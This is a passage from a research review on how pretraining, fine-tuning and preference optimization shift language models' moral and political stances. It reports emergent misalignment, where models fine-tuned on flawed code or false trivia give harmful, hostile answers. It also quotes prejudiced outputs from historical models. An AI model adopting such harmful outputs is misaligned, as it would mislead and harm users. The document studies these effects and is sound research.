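A second study, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026), found that text introduced early in training can have effects that text introduced late does not. The researchers trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They wrote a list of values for an AI assistant, which they call a constitution, and had another model use it to write short moral reflections in the first person. They inserted these reflections into about 10 percent of the training documents, but the reflections made up only 0.55 percent of the training text. For some models the reflections appeared throughout training, and for others only in the final stage of pretraining, but both groups were trained on exactly the same tokens.

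Researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the reflections had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get the drug. The researchers used many such choices to work out how each model ranked 16 values. Models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest. Models trained on them only at the end ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models never trained on them.

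The models with early reflections also chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than those with late ones. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was about 4 points.

These results are compatible with Tice and colleagues' findings if late text is enough to teach a model how to act in familiar situations, but broader priorities need longer exposure. Neither experiment tests that explanation directly. Minder and colleagues' post-training examples also expressed the values in the constitution, and the benefits were smaller when the examples did not express them. Later training can also undo what a model learned earlier. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) changed 2 percent of a model's fine-tuning examples and largely reversed a preference it had learned from 190 million tokens of documents.

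### Models that learned only from old text

Several teams have trained models only on historical text, mainly to study how well models can predict later events or handle ideas that were absent from their training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie-1930, the largest of the three in the next table, on English text from before 1931. They chose that date because American copyright has expired on works from 1930 and earlier. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on text from before the First World War. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained a series of much smaller Polish models.

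| Model | Parameters | Training corpus | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, up to 1930 | Books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, 1700–1913 | Books from Harvard Library (98 percent) |
| Wieszcz-XIX, largest version | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens, 1800–1918 | Polish periodicals, with some books |

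There is little evidence about how these models answer moral and political questions. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM on historical events, reasoning and following instructions, but not on moral questions. The most direct evidence is about talkie.

### Twelve moral verdicts

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, asked whether talking to a model trained on text up to 1930 would change people's belief that morality has declined. For this, they collected examples of the model's moral views and compared them with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

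The researchers turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences. One was about a wife who takes a paid job even though her husband can support them both. Each model completed every sentence with a one-word judgment and then gave a reason in at most 12 words. The researchers sampled 25 answers per sentence from each model and chose one to represent that model, giving priority to the side it took most often.

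The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 subjects. Besides married women's work, these subjects were:

- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- the death penalty and the physical punishment of children
- interracial marriage, sex before marriage and same-sex relations
- women in high political office, the employment of openly gay teachers and police permits for buying guns

The paper prints three of talkie's answers in full. In these, talkie called the death penalty for murder justifiable on the ground that no punishment could be too severe for so dreadful a crime, and hitting a misbehaving child justifiable on the ground that it prevents worse behaviour. It called interracial marriage "unsuccessful", on the ground that racial differences prevent harmony.

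The last two answers rest on claims about consequences, which evidence can support or undermine. If a modern model answers one of these questions differently because its corpus includes later evidence on those claims, the second premise of the debunking argument fails for that question. The answer about the death penalty rests instead on what a murderer deserves.

The figure of 10 out of 12 is weak evidence of how often the models would disagree on moral questions in general, because Yakura and colleagues looked for contested subjects. They drew four of the 12 from a list that favoured questions on which public opinion had changed most since the 1970s. They describe the set as a sample of contested positions rather than of moral topics as a whole.

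The procedure also made both models look more decided than they were. In 94 of 300 initial answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers restricted it to a positive or negative verdict. On euthanasia and physical punishment, the sampled answers split between the two sides. Talkie's answers could also contradict one another in conversation, and participants often pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups differently.

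The researchers compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available opinion polls on the eight subjects that came from Gallup surveys. The verdicts matched majority opinion on five. Random guesses would match at least five of eight about 36 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence that talkie represents public opinion of its period. The polls are also an imperfect standard for opinion around 1930, because Gallup first asked the questions between the mid-1930s and 1969.

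### Prejudice in a Polish model

In one of two tests for prejudice, Kocur prompted the Polish models with a phrase from the period about the position of Jews in Galicia, a region then under Austrian rule. A model with 107 million parameters continued the phrase with a hostile stereotype common in the press of the time. The largest model imitated a population report, with invented figures that contradicted each other. These continuations show that the models can produce antisemitic text in response to a leading prompt, but not how often they do so otherwise.

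Kocur had the largest model continue 2,577 passages that did not mention any national, ethnic or religious group. About 12 percent of the continuations (320) mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 24 percent of the 320, or 0.4 to 3 percent of all the continuations. Five model judges rated a similar set of continuations but did not settle the question, because the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest.

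Kocur reports these rates only for the historical models. A modern Polish model might also produce some prejudiced text from the same prompts, so it is unclear how much of the prejudice comes from the age of the corpus. The test measures how a model continues a newspaper or book, which may differ from how it would answer a moral question.

### Differences other than date

GPT-5.5 and talkie differ in so many ways that a disagreement between them cannot show the effect of the training text's date. Commercial models like GPT-5.5 are far larger than talkie and better at keeping a conversation coherent. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment compares the models as wholes and does not isolate the effect of the historical cutoff.

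Levine and colleagues provide a better control, a "modern twin" of talkie trained on web text. According to the models' release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the twin has the same architecture as talkie and used the same amount of training computation. Researchers could repeat the 12 moral questions with this pair without training a new model. If the twin gave the same answers as GPT-5.5 to most of them, differences in size could no longer explain why talkie and GPT-5.5 disagree.

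In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) have already compared the twins on other questions. They created 866 questions with answers from texts published between 1831 and 1930. They measured how often a model gave an authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong or anachronistic alternatives. On questions about missing phrases and sentences, talkie succeeded 39.5 percent of the time and its twin 18.2 percent. On questions of knowledge and inference, the figures were 44.0 and 34.1 percent.

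Talkie did worst on questions that called for a short passage from a particular point of view, such as that of a religious magazine in 1903. It chose the authentic passage 24.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.6 percent for the twin. Each question has three to seven wrong alternatives, so random guessing would succeed 12.5 to 25 percent of the time when there is one right answer. Training on old text evidently brings a model closer to the language and knowledge of its period, but talkie is still poor at distinguishing historical viewpoints.

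The twins' training texts differ in kind as well as date. Talkie's corpus consists of printed material such as books, newspapers and patents, whereas the web also contains forum posts, product reviews and personal blogs. People may express harsher or more tolerant views in casual writing than in print. Comparing a model trained on print from before 1931 with one trained on today's web therefore cannot by itself separate changes in moral opinion from changes in the kind of writing.

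Another difference is that talkie's text contains scanning errors, because all of it comes from physical documents and the software that converts scans into text often garbles the words. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns only 30 percent as efficiently from such text as from versions that people have transcribed. Simple automatic cleaning raises the figure to about 70 percent. A model that has learned less from each document may give cruder or less consistent moral answers for reasons unrelated to the values of 1930.

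Cleaning can also change what a corpus is about. Kocur's method discarded lines with few alphabetic words, which removed about half the digits in the scanned Polish text and thinned out tables and price lists. In a sample of passages from the same source, 45 percent were too garbled to correct. If cheap newspapers scan worse than well-printed books, discarding unreadable text would also reduce the share of opinions that appeared mainly in newspapers.

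Post-training can bring modern values back into a model. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie on examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a Claude model to judge its responses during preference optimization and fine-tuned it again on conversations with another Claude model. They accept that this made its behaviour less true to the period. After the process, an earlier, smaller version wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern chatbots.

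It is unclear how much Claude influenced the 12 moral verdicts, because Yakura and colleagues say in one appendix that their historical model was instruction-tuned and in another that it was not. If the verdicts came from the base model, Claude had no influence on them. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, whose example responses could use only words from a historical source passage and a short list of common function words.

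Some later text also reached the base models by mistake. Talkie can produce a few details about the Second World War and the division of Germany, and TypewriterLM gave an answer that Luo and colleagues traced to a text about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. That text entered the training data because library catalogues sometimes date a whole journal by its first issue. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after the cutoff would be harder to detect than events, because no single date or name identifies them.

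Differences in whose writing survived are the hardest to correct. Historical corpora contain little by people who could not read, could not get published or wrote things that no library kept. TypewriterLM's corpus comes almost entirely from American and British collections. About four-fifths of the text in Kocur's Polish corpus comes from one digitizing institution, and the corpus lacks the Polish National Library's newspapers because Kocur could not download them at the time.

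Published writers also disagreed with each other, and Underwood and colleagues give the example of the British official Thomas Macaulay's role in the rise of Western education in India. In 1882, a colonial government report credited Macaulay's advocacy as decisive. In 1922, the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu argued that Indians themselves had led the way, and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. Both texts are old enough for talkie's corpus. A model trained on many colonial reports and few nationalist histories would probably favour the report's account, and one trained on the opposite balance might favour Basu's, even if both corpora contained only documents from before 1931.

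## How instruction and preference datasets change political stances

Post-training made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how far post-training on widely used datasets changes a model's stances. They repeatedly tested four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3, during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

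### Drift magnitude and drift time

The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions come from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. The researchers kept only those that call for a value judgment, so "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" would qualify but a question about the current immigration rate would not.

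The models wrote five responses to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each response supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities for each topic. Support and opposition refer to the topic, not the wording of the question, so answering "yes" to closing the gates counts as opposing immigration. Two of the researchers checked 100 responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent.

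Drift magnitude is the change in one of the three numbers between the start and end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the number comes within the 95 percent confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. Suppose a model's neutral score on immigration starts at 0.35, reaches 0.70 at step 500, peaks at 0.75 at step 2,000 and ends at 0.73 at step 5,500. If the interval around the peak runs from 0.68 to 0.82, the score first enters it at step 500. Then

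drift magnitude = 0.73 − 0.35 = 0.38

drift time = 500 / 5,500 = 0.09

Drift time means little when the magnitude is close to zero, because the score may have been within the interval from the beginning.

### Two ordinary instruction datasets

For supervised fine-tuning, Bhatia and colleagues trained separate copies of each base model on two popular datasets. WildChat provided about 256,000 examples from real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot. Alpaca provided about 47,000 examples, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written examples.

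The figures in the invented example match the actual result for Llama-3-3B on immigration. Training on WildChat raised the model's neutral score by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral score by only 0.01 but the support score by 0.15. Since the support, neutral and opposition scores add up to 1, opposition must have fallen by about 0.16.

The change may have happened faster than the measured drift time of 0.09. Training on WildChat took about 6,000 steps, and the researchers saved a version every 500, so 0.09 corresponds to the first version they could test.

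To explain the difference, the researchers searched both datasets for examples similar to the test questions. They classified 72.3 percent of the matching WildChat examples as neutral and 67 percent of the matching Alpaca examples as supportive. They attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote its responses and often declined to take sides. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62 percent were refusals and 38 percent were balanced discussions. Much of the rise in neutrality may therefore come from models learning to decline to answer.

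Alpaca's supportive responses are harder to interpret politically, because supporting immigration or climate action is usually left-wing while supporting the death penalty is usually right-wing. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that generated instruction data tends to be too agreeable in general. Alternatively, Alpaca may have passed on opinions from text-davinci-003, whose poll answers Santurkar and colleagues had found closest to those of liberal, well-educated people.

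The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of stance, because WildChat has more than five times as many examples as Alpaca and its prompts are more conversational. But all the copies of a model started from the same pretraining, so the choice of instruction dataset caused the difference between them.

Developers use both Alpaca and WildChat to teach models to follow instructions. They might prefer Alpaca because it is small or WildChat because its conversations are real, and neither reason has to do with politics. A developer could easily have picked the other dataset, so this is a more realistic counterfactual than replacing Wikipedia with Grokipedia. One dataset made the model more supportive of immigration, while the other made it less willing to take a position rather than turning it against immigration.

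Other ordinary datasets can have similar side effects, as Kamal and colleagues found with the political compass test.

### Why standard preference data has less effect

Supervised fine-tuning makes everything in an example response more likely, including any opinion it expresses. Preference optimization mainly reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one. If both responses favour immigration and the preferred one is simply clearer, training should make the model write more clearly without changing its stance much.

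Bhatia and colleagues compared three algorithms for this stage:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a separate model to score responses as the raters would. It then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.
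- Simple preference optimization (SimPO) also trains on the pairs, but its pressure on the model weakens once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

The quantity that DPO reduces for each pair can be written as

ln(1 + r^(−β))

where r is the factor by which the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one have grown since training began, and β is a setting, here 0.1. At the start r is 1, which gives 0.69. Even when r reaches 1,000 the result is still 0.41, so training continues to push the two responses apart.

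The researchers applied the algorithms to their fine-tuned models using UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular datasets with about 61,000 response pairs each. They describe the resulting drift as minimal. They also found that the two responses in most pairs express nearly the same stance and differ mainly in length, tone or style.

But their UltraFeedback results include some substantial changes. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, and PPO raised it by 0.20. SimPO also raised support for immigration by 0.18, slightly more than the 0.15 that Llama-3-3B gained from Alpaca. "Minimal" better describes the abortion results, where no score changed by more than 0.13.

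All three algorithms made the model less neutral on each of the three topics in the results table, by between 0.05 and 0.24. This may be because UltraFeedback's ratings reward helpful responses, and a refusal is rarely the more helpful of two responses. A model that had learned from WildChat to decline political questions could lose some of that habit without encountering any new political opinions.

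### Preference pairs with opposite values

Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the similarity of the pairs limits the drift by creating a dataset whose paired responses deliberately differed in values. They took 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics and had a Qwen model write two responses to each, one supporting the relevant position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset, the preferred response was always the supporting one, and in the other it was always the opposing one.

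The table shows results for the Llama-3-3B model first trained on WildChat. Each figure is the change in the score for the preferred side.

| Topic | Preferred side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate change action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
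| Climate change action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

With DPO, the same model could end up strongly for or against abortion depending only on which response in each pair was labeled "preferred". Both versions used the same prompts and responses, which few experiments do, so differences in subject matter, length or style cannot explain the result.

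Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already has and moves it only partway towards others. The immigration results fit this description, but those for several other topics do not. When the preference data favoured opposing responses, DPO raised the opposing score by more than 0.5 on five of the 11 topics, so opposition must have become the model's main stance there, however rare it was before.

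The researchers attribute the algorithms' different effects to their design, such as PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting point, and they found that weakening this penalty allowed larger shifts. But the learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the parameters, was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. This could account for part of DPO's greater effect.

PPO did not always preserve the earlier stances either. The paper reports that in models first trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and opposition to progressive economic and social policies by 0.54. It gives identical amounts of drift for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B after Alpaca, which is probably a copying error. Whichever model the figures belong to, they contradict the general claim that PPO largely preserves what models learn in supervised fine-tuning.

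With standard data, supervised fine-tuning still has more influence because it comes first and establishes stances that similar preference pairs do little to reverse. The synthetic pairs show that this depends on the data, and that a developer could change a model's politics at either stage.

### Released models before and after post-training

Comparisons of released models also find that post-training changes political answers. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models were clearly to the left of their base versions, which scored near zero. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports the same pattern in the Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and concludes that instruction tuning creates or greatly amplifies the models' partisan lean. Some of this gap may arise because base models answer inconsistently and their answers average out near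 the centre.

Neutral answers also become more common, as they did after training on WildChat. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tests models on politicians' social media posts, the share of neutral responses rose between the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models: from 3.1 to 22.1 percent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 percent for Llama, and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent for Qwen. However, *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that partisan structure can remain inside a model after post-training has made its text balanced.

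Studies that compare only the first and last versions of each model cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference optimization. Bhatia and colleagues were able to separate them by saving versions during both stages.

### Instruction data written to be political

Other researchers have fine-tuned models on openly political examples. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) introduced IdeoINST, a dataset of about 6,000 questions on six topics, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning response. Fine-tuning on 100 examples was enough to shift a model's stance across topics, and the effect persisted when political examples made up only 2 percent of the training data. Ceron and colleagues found a similar share of political documents in Olmo 3's post-training data, although those documents did not all push a model in the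 same direction.

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses IdeoINST to measure how much training on one topic affects the others. One IdeoINST question is whether the American criminal justice system treats Black people less fairly than white people. The left-leaning response is that it does, based on disparities in arrests and sentencing, while the right-leaning response is that each case should be judged individually.

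They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on right-leaning responses about a single topic, then scored the models' answers on five other topics from −1 (left) to 1 (right). They measured spillover as the root-mean-square change across those five topics. It ranged from 0.29 to 0.85 across all the models and training topics, with the highest value coming from training Llama-3.1-8B on crime. That model's original scores on the other five topics averaged −0.55, so a uniform rightward shift of 0.85 would have moved the average to 0.30, right of centre.

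Zhang and colleagues then froze a small set of neurons (the model's internal units) whose activity differed between left-trained and right-trained versions on every topic. This reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average spillover from 0.63 to 0.42, while freezing randomly chosen neurons did not help, so the spillover seems to depend partly on a representation of left and right that the topics share.

The size of these shifts partly reflects the test. The prompts asked for a response with a political leaning, and the model judge could label it only left or right, so even a model that would normally decline to take a side was counted as partisan. Bhatia and colleagues' test had a neutral option, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

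The political slant in training data can be much subtler. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, GPT-4.1's politics shifted after training on answers to 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose. For example, the right-leaning answer on how best to choose a tax base stresses the efficiency costs of taxing capital, while the left-leaning one stresses how concentrated capital income is among the rich. Both answers are defensible but select different considerations.

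On ten kinds of question outside economics, the right-leaning set moved the model 0.19 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and the left-leaning set moved it 0.17 to the left. On 159 forced-choice questions, which can be scored without a model judge, the left-trained version chose the left-leaning option 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a version trained on balanced economics answers and 23 percent for the right-trained version.

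Both shifts shrank when the researchers mixed in an equal amount of general assistant data, the leftward one to 0.10 and the rightward one to 0.02. The right-leaning answers moved Google's Gemma-3 only 0.04 to the right, while balanced economics answers moved it 0.06, so the rightward shift on that measure cannot be attributed to the answers' slant. On the forced-choice questions, however, the right-leaning answers had a larger effect than the balanced ones.

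Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's political answers without making them consistently more liberal or conservative. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a model to prefer sports teams from American coastal areas and another to prefer Southern teams. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but they were usually similar to each other and had no clear liberal or conservative lean.

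## Fine-tuning that changes moral judgments

Terry's training examples were about sports teams, but they changed a model's political answers. Moral answers can also change after training on unrelated material, such as computer code or wrong trivia answers. Other researchers have trained models directly on moral judgments, or on examples that give a model a new identity.

### Training on moral judgments

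In *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 on the World Values Survey, which asked people in 55 countries how justifiable they found 19 things, such as divorce, abortion and political violence. They turned each rating into a sentence about the respondent's country, for example one saying that a person there believes getting a divorce is never justifiable.

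To score the model, they gave it the beginning of a sentence, such as "In Egypt getting a divorce is", and compared the probabilities of opposite endings:

ln [p("right") / p("wrong")]

In an invented example, "right" has a probability of 0.02 before training and "wrong" has 0.01. The score is ln 2 = 0.69, which counts as approval. If training changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.03, the score becomes −1.10, which counts as disapproval. The researchers averaged the scores from five pairs of endings. One pair works badly because "always justifiable" and "never justifiable" end in the same word, and the formula uses only the probability of the last token.

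The table shows how closely the scores correlated with the survey's average ratings.

| Test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of countries and topics | 0.271 | 0.832 |
| Countries absent from training | 0.225 | 0.759 |
| Topics absent from training | 0.286 | 0.508 |

The model did better on new countries than on new topics, probably because people almost everywhere condemn violence more than divorce. A model that has learned this pattern can apply it to any country.

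Most of the training taught GPT-2 what people in a named country think. This need not affect the model's default judgments, but the training made them less like those of English speakers. On 100 actions presented without naming a country, the correlation between GPT-2's scores and English speakers' ratings fell from 0.80 before the training to about 0.71 after it.

A trade-off between groups also appears in newer models. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) compared three models with World Values Survey answers from 63 demographic groups in three countries. They then fine-tuned each model on the five groups it matched worst, using fewer than 1,200 examples. For the Polish model Bielik, this reduced the mismatch by 16.8 percent, and the match improved for all five groups. The worst-matched groups were elderly Americans before fine-tuning and elderly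 Chinese people afterward. Improving the match for the original five was bound to change the ranking somewhat, but after comparing results by country, the researchers concluded that training had moved the mismatch rather than removed it.

Training can also teach a model to follow an ethical theory. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. They had Claude Sonnet 4 choose an action for each dilemma as a utilitarian (who aims for the best outcome), a deontologist (who asks what duties apply), and a virtue ethicist (who asks what a good person would do). They then used reinforcement learning to reward a small Qwen3 model for choosing the same action Claude had chosen under a given theory and for reasoning in that theory's terms. On dilemmas outside the training set, the model's score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism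 and by 0.450 for deontology.

These gains look larger than the change in the model's choices. For each theory f, An and Du calculate s(f), the share of the theory's recommended actions that the model chooses, and convert it to

exp(s(f)/τ) / Σ exp(s(g)/τ)

where the sum runs over all three theories and τ is a setting. At τ = 0.1, a model that agreed with utilitarianism 80 percent of the time and with the other two theories 60 percent of the time would score 0.79 for utilitarianism. A gain of 0.757 is mathematically possible only if τ is below about 0.5, so the reported scores must magnify differences to some extent.

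A model could also appear to have learned a good deal of deontology by always choosing the first of the two actions, which is the deontological choice in 74.7 percent of test cases. The model improved most on utilitarianism, where this shortcut is much less useful because the first action is the recommended one in only 58.5 percent of cases.

In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found much weaker generalization. They trained BERT, an early language model, to identify which moral concern a situation involves, such as fairness or authority. Its accuracy was much lower on new cases than on its training examples, even where it had learned those examples almost perfectly. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples brought no improvement on one dataset and only a slight one on another. On a comparison task, deciding whether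 a text is positive or negative, accuracy rose towards 100 percent.

Liu and colleagues argue that models generalize between texts with similar meanings, whereas morally similar situations can have little else in common. Their dataset uses the same moral label, "authority", for throwing a child out of his own birthday party and for hiding marijuana use from one's mother. But people might disagree about those labels, and inconsistent labels would also limit accuracy, no matter how good the model is.

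The two studies are compatible. An and Du's model had to choose between two actions in dilemmas from the same collection as its training examples, and its training had included reasoning from a stated aim. Teaching a model to apply one theory to familiar kinds of dilemma may be much easier than teaching it to recognize what is morally important in any situation.

### Flawed code and false trivia

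In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on examples in which the assistant writes code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. The educational control is especially informative because it also contains flawed code but doesn't suggest that the assistant is harming an unsuspecting user.

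In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer or comparable models. They asked every model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After flawed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
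| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The flaws caused most of the drop in every model, though secure code lowered the Qwen models' scores as well.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either flawed code or 800 trivia questions with wrong answers. They then retrained the models on secure code or correct trivia. At each stage, they collected ten responses to each of 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and a model judge rated the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). They counted only the worst response to each prompt.

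The largest model averaged 1.29 before training, 4.20 after training on false trivia and 1.72 after retraining. When asked about immigration after the false trivia training, it replied that countries should "completely close their borders to immigrants". Training on flawed code raised the average less, to 2.66, and retraining lowered it to 1.69. Retraining worked less well on the two smaller models trained on false trivia, which still averaged 3.09 and 3.38 afterward.

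### The moral foundations questionnaire

Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory. Kirgis (2025) explains in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* that the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed the theory to account for moral disagreement between liberals and conservatives. It holds that moral judgments rest on several distinct concerns. Liberals mainly stress care and fairness, while conservatives weigh these more equally with loyalty, authority and purity.

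The current version of the questionnaire has 36 statements and divides fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that people should get what they deserve). Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). A respondent's profile consists of their average rating for each foundation.

A moral foundations profile is meant to show which concerns matter most to a person. Someone who averages 5 on care and 3 on loyalty has the same priorities as someone who averages 4 and 2, though the second person tends to give lower ratings. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), which compares models with Chinese and American respondents, therefore standardizes each respondent's ratings around their own average. This removes differences in how readily respondents give high ratings, but it would also hide the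 change if a model became less concerned with all six foundations at once.

To detect any change from the original model, Vaugrante and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. Negative scores fall on the side the original model favoured when asked directly about its morals. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Foundation | Before | After false trivia | After correct trivia | After flawed code | After secure code |
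|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.47 | −0.50 |
| Equality | 0.23 | −0.33 | 0.06 | −0.44 | 0.12 |
| Proportionality | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.49 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Loyalty | −0.11 | 0.13 | −0.15 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Authority | −0.31 | 0.24 | −0.35 | −0.41 | −0.25 |
| Purity | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.13 | −0.29 | 0.08 |

On the original rating scale, a care score of −0.50 means the model rated every caring statement a 5, and a score of 0.25 means it gave an average rating of 2. The false trivia therefore changed the typical answer from "describes me extremely well" to "slightly describes me", and the correct trivia changed it back.

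After fine-tuning on false trivia, the model's ratings for care, proportionality and authority all averaged about 2 and hardly varied. It may have learned to give many kinds of statement a low rating whatever their content, rather than to reject care in particular. That can't be the whole explanation, because its answers on the other three moral foundations varied more.

The results for flawed code are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on it left the care score almost unchanged and moved the other five scores further towards the original model's stated preference. But the fine-tuned model also wrote that same-sex marriage is immoral and that nobody should allow it, so the questionnaire did not capture a change that was obvious in the model's written answers.

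The opposite happened with the middle-sized model trained on trivia. Retraining restored its questionnaire answers but not its behaviour. Its care score on the questionnaire went from −0.50 to 0.10 after the trivia training, then back to −0.49 after retraining. Its harmfulness rating fell only from 3.39 to 3.09 with retraining, compared with 1.32 originally.

Part of the problem may be that the questionnaire asks models to describe themselves. Vaugrante and colleagues also found some of its statements ambiguous. An alternative test, the moral foundations vignettes, describes specific acts and asks how wrong they are. In one, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders. Kirgis cites earlier work by Nunes and colleagues in which models' answers to the questionnaire and the vignettes were inconsistent. Vignettes have their own weaknesses, since models' moral answers can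 change with the wording of a dilemma, as Himmelreich (2026) shows in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models to test whether they have a stable moral outlook or only reproduce familiar moral language. They found that moral foundations correspond to distinguishable patterns of activity. These patterns form during pretraining, and post-training partly rearranges them. Artificially strengthening a pattern shifted the model's moral judgments predictably. Models therefore distinguish the foundations internally, even though their questionnaire ratings are a poor guide to how they will behave.

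### Training that suggests another era or identity

If fine-tuning on wrong trivia answers can make a model act like a malicious assistant, fine-tuning on other examples might make it act like someone from another century. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 historical characters, ten of them real people. For each character, another model wrote 300 example answers in the character's voice.

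The training mainly made the model's role-play more convincing. In general, a model that ordinarily states that the Earth orbits the Sun will assert the opposite when playing Aristotle. With only a prompt telling it whom to play, the model gave the right identity every time, and a model judge gave its answers to broader questions an average of 59.0 out of 100 for staying in character. With both the prompt and fine-tuning, that average rose to 86.8, and the model answered questions about its name, birthplace and era in character 98.4 percent of the time.

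Sturgeon and colleagues also gave the model up to 32 biographical facts about a character without naming them. The more facts the prompt contained, the more often the model adopted the character's identity, so a model can infer a historical character from indirect clues. However, these facts were in the prompt, not in training data.

Fine-tuning a model on old texts does not always make it express the opinions in them. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a 110-million-parameter model fine-tuned on astronomy texts that place the Earth at the centre of the universe. The share of its continuations that endorsed this view fell from 3.3 percent to 1.9 percent. The model had learned the style of the texts but not their central claim. A model this small writes erratically, so a larger one might learn more.

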